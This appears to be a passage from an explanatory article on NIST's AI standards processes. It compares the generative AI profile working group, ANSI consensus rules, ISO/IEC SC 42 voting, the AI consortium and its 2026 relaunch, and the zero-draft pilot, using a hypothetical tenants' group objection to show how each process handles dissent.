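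OMB credits private-sector leadership for the strength of the US standards system and wants agencies to benefit from companies' expertise. The rules also give outsiders something to enforce, but they are less strict than they appear. Contreras (2019) noted in *Understanding “Balance” Requirements for Standards-Development Organizations* that criteria such as balance have no generally accepted definition and that standards bodies apply them differently. ANSI requires a test for dominance by one interest only when someone complains in writing. OMB warns that fees and ways of participating can affect whether small firms and public interest groups take part.

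NIST could in principle have used a consensus process, since its Information Technology Laboratory and the lab's predecessors have held ANSI accreditation since 1984. Under NIST's *Procedures for the Development of American National Standards* (2025), the laboratory allows at least 30 days to recruit voters and normally 30 for the ballot, plus 30 for a second ballot if objections remain or the text changes substantively. With a second ballot, these steps take 90 days in sequence, and NIST had 88 between the draft profile and its deadline. Recruiting voters earlier would still have left little time to resolve objections. The accreditation is for information exchange standards and may not extend to a guide on managing risk.

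### The international route for AI

Much of the formal work on AI standards takes place in SC 42, a subcommittee run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO created it in 2017, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides its secretariat. Countries vote through their national standards bodies. In the US, a mirror committee at the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) works out the national position.

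Companies are prominent on that committee. INCITS's *AI* page listed officers from CertientAI, Google, Accenture and Microsoft, and its *Artificial Intelligence* page listed other participants including IBM, Intel, John Deere and the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente. A small charity may be entitled to take part but still face several full-time standards specialists.

The general rules, in the directives of ISO/IEC (2026), take a standard through these main steps:

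1. Countries vote on whether to start the project, normally over 12 weeks. Two-thirds of the participating members voting must agree, and at least four or five must supply experts.
2. The experts write a working draft.
3. The committee circulates a draft for comment for at least eight weeks, although it can skip this step.
4. Countries vote on an enquiry draft for 12 weeks.
5. They vote on the final draft for six weeks, unless the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes.

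An enquiry or final draft passes if two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions and votes against without technical comments don't count. The US cannot block a standard alone. For example, if 24 participating members vote and nobody else does, it takes seven votes against to stop the draft.

The committee must respond to all comments on committee drafts and enquiry drafts. It must also try in good faith to resolve "sustained opposition" from an important part of the interests concerned, but such opposition is not a veto. ISO/IEC cancels projects that have not reached the final ballot after 36 months, though this limit can be extended once by up to 12 months. SC 42's parent committee, JTC 1, has its own supplement to these general rules.

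NIST takes part in this system as one stakeholder among many. *The International AI Standards Landscape*, a NIST slide deck from March 2026, lists the agency's SC 42 projects. One addresses risks in generative AI systems, and another, for which NIST supplies the editor, defines a data format for reporting AI incidents. Both overlap with the profile, but in SC 42 NIST has to persuade other countries.

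### Whether federal law explains the lack of votes

The Federal Advisory Committee Act may be part of the reason NIST took individual input without asking the working group to vote. The Act requires agencies that set up advisory committees to give them a charter, balanced membership and meetings that are generally open to the public. Current federal regulations (eCFR) exempt groups whose attendees give individual advice to federal officials. The 2017 Code of Federal Regulations exempted groups from which officials sought advice "on an individual basis and not from the group as a whole".

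The working group fits that exemption fairly well, since NIST asked its members for comments and kept control of the text. A vote on recommendations would have looked much more like advice from the group as a whole. Members could still agree with each other. An appendix to the older rules, *41 C.F.R. Appendix A to Subpart A of Part 102–3*, explained that an emerging consensus at a public meeting does not automatically make the Act apply.

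This gave NIST a good legal reason to avoid votes, but the agency does not seem to have cited it. NIST also had a practical reason, since a vote among self-selected members would have shown little about wider opinion.

### The consortium and its agreement

In a Federal Register notice (2023), NIST invited organisations to send letters of interest in joining the consortium. Those it accepted would sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Individuals cannot join in their own right. According to NIST's July 2026 FAQs, each organisation's agreement must name everyone who works on the consortium's projects, even informally. Foreign organisations may apply, and NIST screens all applicants.

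The consortium started with about 200 partners, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Tabassi counted more than 280 members in June 2024, and slides by NIST (2026) listed more than 290 in March 2026, so most of the growth came by June 2024.

Tabassi's slides listed five original work areas: risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming, and safety and security. The risk management group was reportedly also meant to produce a voluntary template for reporting on use of the profile. No published template has been found, so it is unclear whether the group finished it or what organisations would have reported.

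Some of the working group's subject matter passed to the consortium. The Software & Information Industry Association, or SIIA (2024), told NIST in June 2024 that it was helping to develop the profile "as a member of" the consortium. NIST had not yet finished the text, so the consortium's work overlapped with the profile's development. However, NIST does not appear to have announced a formal handover.

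There is no sign that NIST transferred the members either. A volunteer could have taken part in the consortium only if an organisation joined it and named them in its agreement. A consultant with a company might have met this condition, but a retired teacher with no affiliation could not have. The clearest continuity is among NIST's own staff. Mark Przybocki, one of the working group's nine leads, presented the laboratory's AI programme in 2026. Jesse Dunietz, who co-wrote the profile, now leads NIST's AI standards and guidelines group.

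NIST justifies the consortium by arguing that joint research needs more than comments on a text. Jacob Taylor, a NIST adviser, said in 2023 that NIST wanted a "highly interactive" institute because the technology was emerging so quickly, and that the consortium could help the community's approach to safety keep pace. Members can contribute products, data and models as well as expertise. NIST's March 2026 slides also list access to private benchmarks and proprietary data, which a public comment period could not easily provide, among the benefits of its research and data agreements.

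The public sees less of the consortium's work, however. FedScoop reported in May 2026 that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The amended agreement also restricts members to a fixed statement when they describe the consortium in public and requires them to send outside articles to NIST for clearance. McDonald published his working group comments online, but he could not safely assume he would be free to do the same in the consortium.

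### The 2026 relaunch and the AI RMF revision

On 29 May 2026 NIST dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and widened its scope to AI measurement, innovation and adoption, including wider use of US-developed AI. It set up six task groups:

- AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation, which will prepare an early draft of a standard
- Annotation for AI risks and validity, which will support NIST's programme for assessing the effects of AI
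- Evaluation and measurement methods, which will identify gaps in the science
- Bias and limitations of generative AI, which will work with IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, on problems such as false reasoning and leaked information
- Documentation cards, which will produce templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests
- Chemical and biological security, which NIST is restarting from the earlier consortium

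None of them has the general task of managing generative AI risk. The documentation group may produce something similar to the reporting template, but its job is to describe AI systems and tests, not to report how an organisation applies the profile.

NIST admits organisations that send complete letters of interest on a first-come, first-served basis. Existing members don't need to reapply but must sign an amendment. There is no deadline, and MeriTalk reported that NIST would probably review applications twice a year. This process is simple to run, but it does nothing to ensure a balance between companies that sell AI and people affected by it. Craig Burkhardt, NIST's deputy director, presented the expansion as a way to draw on the broader community's capabilities. In July, NIST expected the consortium's activities to resume in earnest in August.

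The relaunch followed the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called on NIST to convene the consortium. The plan also instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF. In March 2026 NIST listed a revised AI RMF as upcoming. Although the instruction names only the AI RMF, NIST may have to revise the profile too, because the profile builds on the AI RMF and covers disinformation, harmful bias and environmental impacts.

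NIST wrote the AI RMF after public consultation, but an administration can tell it to remove subjects, and members of the working group and consortium have no vote on that. To remove subjects from an ISO standard, the US would have to persuade other countries. That requirement also makes it harder to correct errors in a standard quickly.

### One objection in each arrangement

Suppose a tenants' group with two employees reads a draft on reporting AI incidents. The draft lets a landlord's software supplier decide which chatbot failures to record. The group objects that rejected rental applicants should also be able to report failures, because the supplier may never hear about them.

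One of the two employees could have joined the working group as an individual and posted the objection in the workspace. NIST could have adopted it, ignored it or cut the whole passage, and had no known duty to explain its decision. The employees' organization could have objected again during the public comment period, also with no assurance of a reply.

Under ANSI's rules, the group could seek a vote if it had a direct and material interest, or could object during the public review. The developer would have to reply with reasons and, if it rejected the requested change, report the unresolved objection to the voters, who could still approve the draft by the required majority. The group could appeal if the developer had never considered its point, but would have no guaranteed right to appeal merely because the voters disagreed.

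At SC 42 the objection could be dropped much earlier. The tenants' group has no vote, so it would have to persuade the US mirror committee to include the point in the national comments. ISO says that national members make enquiry drafts available to the widest possible range of stakeholders, but the US could still leave the objection out. If the US did submit it, SC 42 would have to respond. A point first raised at the final ballot would be held for the next review, because ISO/IEC allows no technical changes at that stage.

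Some organisations can take part directly in ISO and IEC work as non-voting liaisons. They must be non-profit and multinational, and have a process for reaching consensus among their own stakeholders. A local tenants' group would not qualify, though an international federation of such groups might.

To raise the objection in the consortium, the tenants' group would need to be a legal entity, offer relevant expertise or data, pass NIST's screening and sign the agreement. Its two employees could then speak directly to AI companies in a task group, which might be more persuasive than a written comment. But no known rule requires the task group to answer them, and they could not freely describe the consortium's discussions in public.

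### Zero drafts

NIST is now trying to combine broad public input with a formal vote by writing "zero drafts", which are detailed proposals for standards, before a standards body starts work. NIST asks the public which topics to choose, publishes a concept paper or outline, and then revises a full draft through further rounds of input. It gives the draft to a standards body, which can change it under its own rules.

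The case for this is that AI standards need to arrive quickly and draw on expertise from people who rarely attend standards meetings. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* lists emails, listening sessions, a federal coordination group and the consortium as sources of input, so an individual can contribute without joining anything. Submissions become part of the public record, and NIST may acknowledge significant contributions, so suggestions should be easier to trace than they were in the working group.

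The tenants' group could send its objection at the zero-draft stage, when the text is easiest to change. NIST would still decide whether to include it, and the standards body could remove it later. Contributing to a zero draft would not give the group a vote on the final text, so to defend the change it would need to join the formal process, with all the costs that involves, or find an ally who was taking part.

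NIST chose two topics for the pilot: public documentation of datasets and models, and AI testing and evaluation. It released a full draft on documentation in July 2026 and took comments until 16 September. In mid-August the draft on testing was still an outline, and NIST had not yet handed either document to a standards body.
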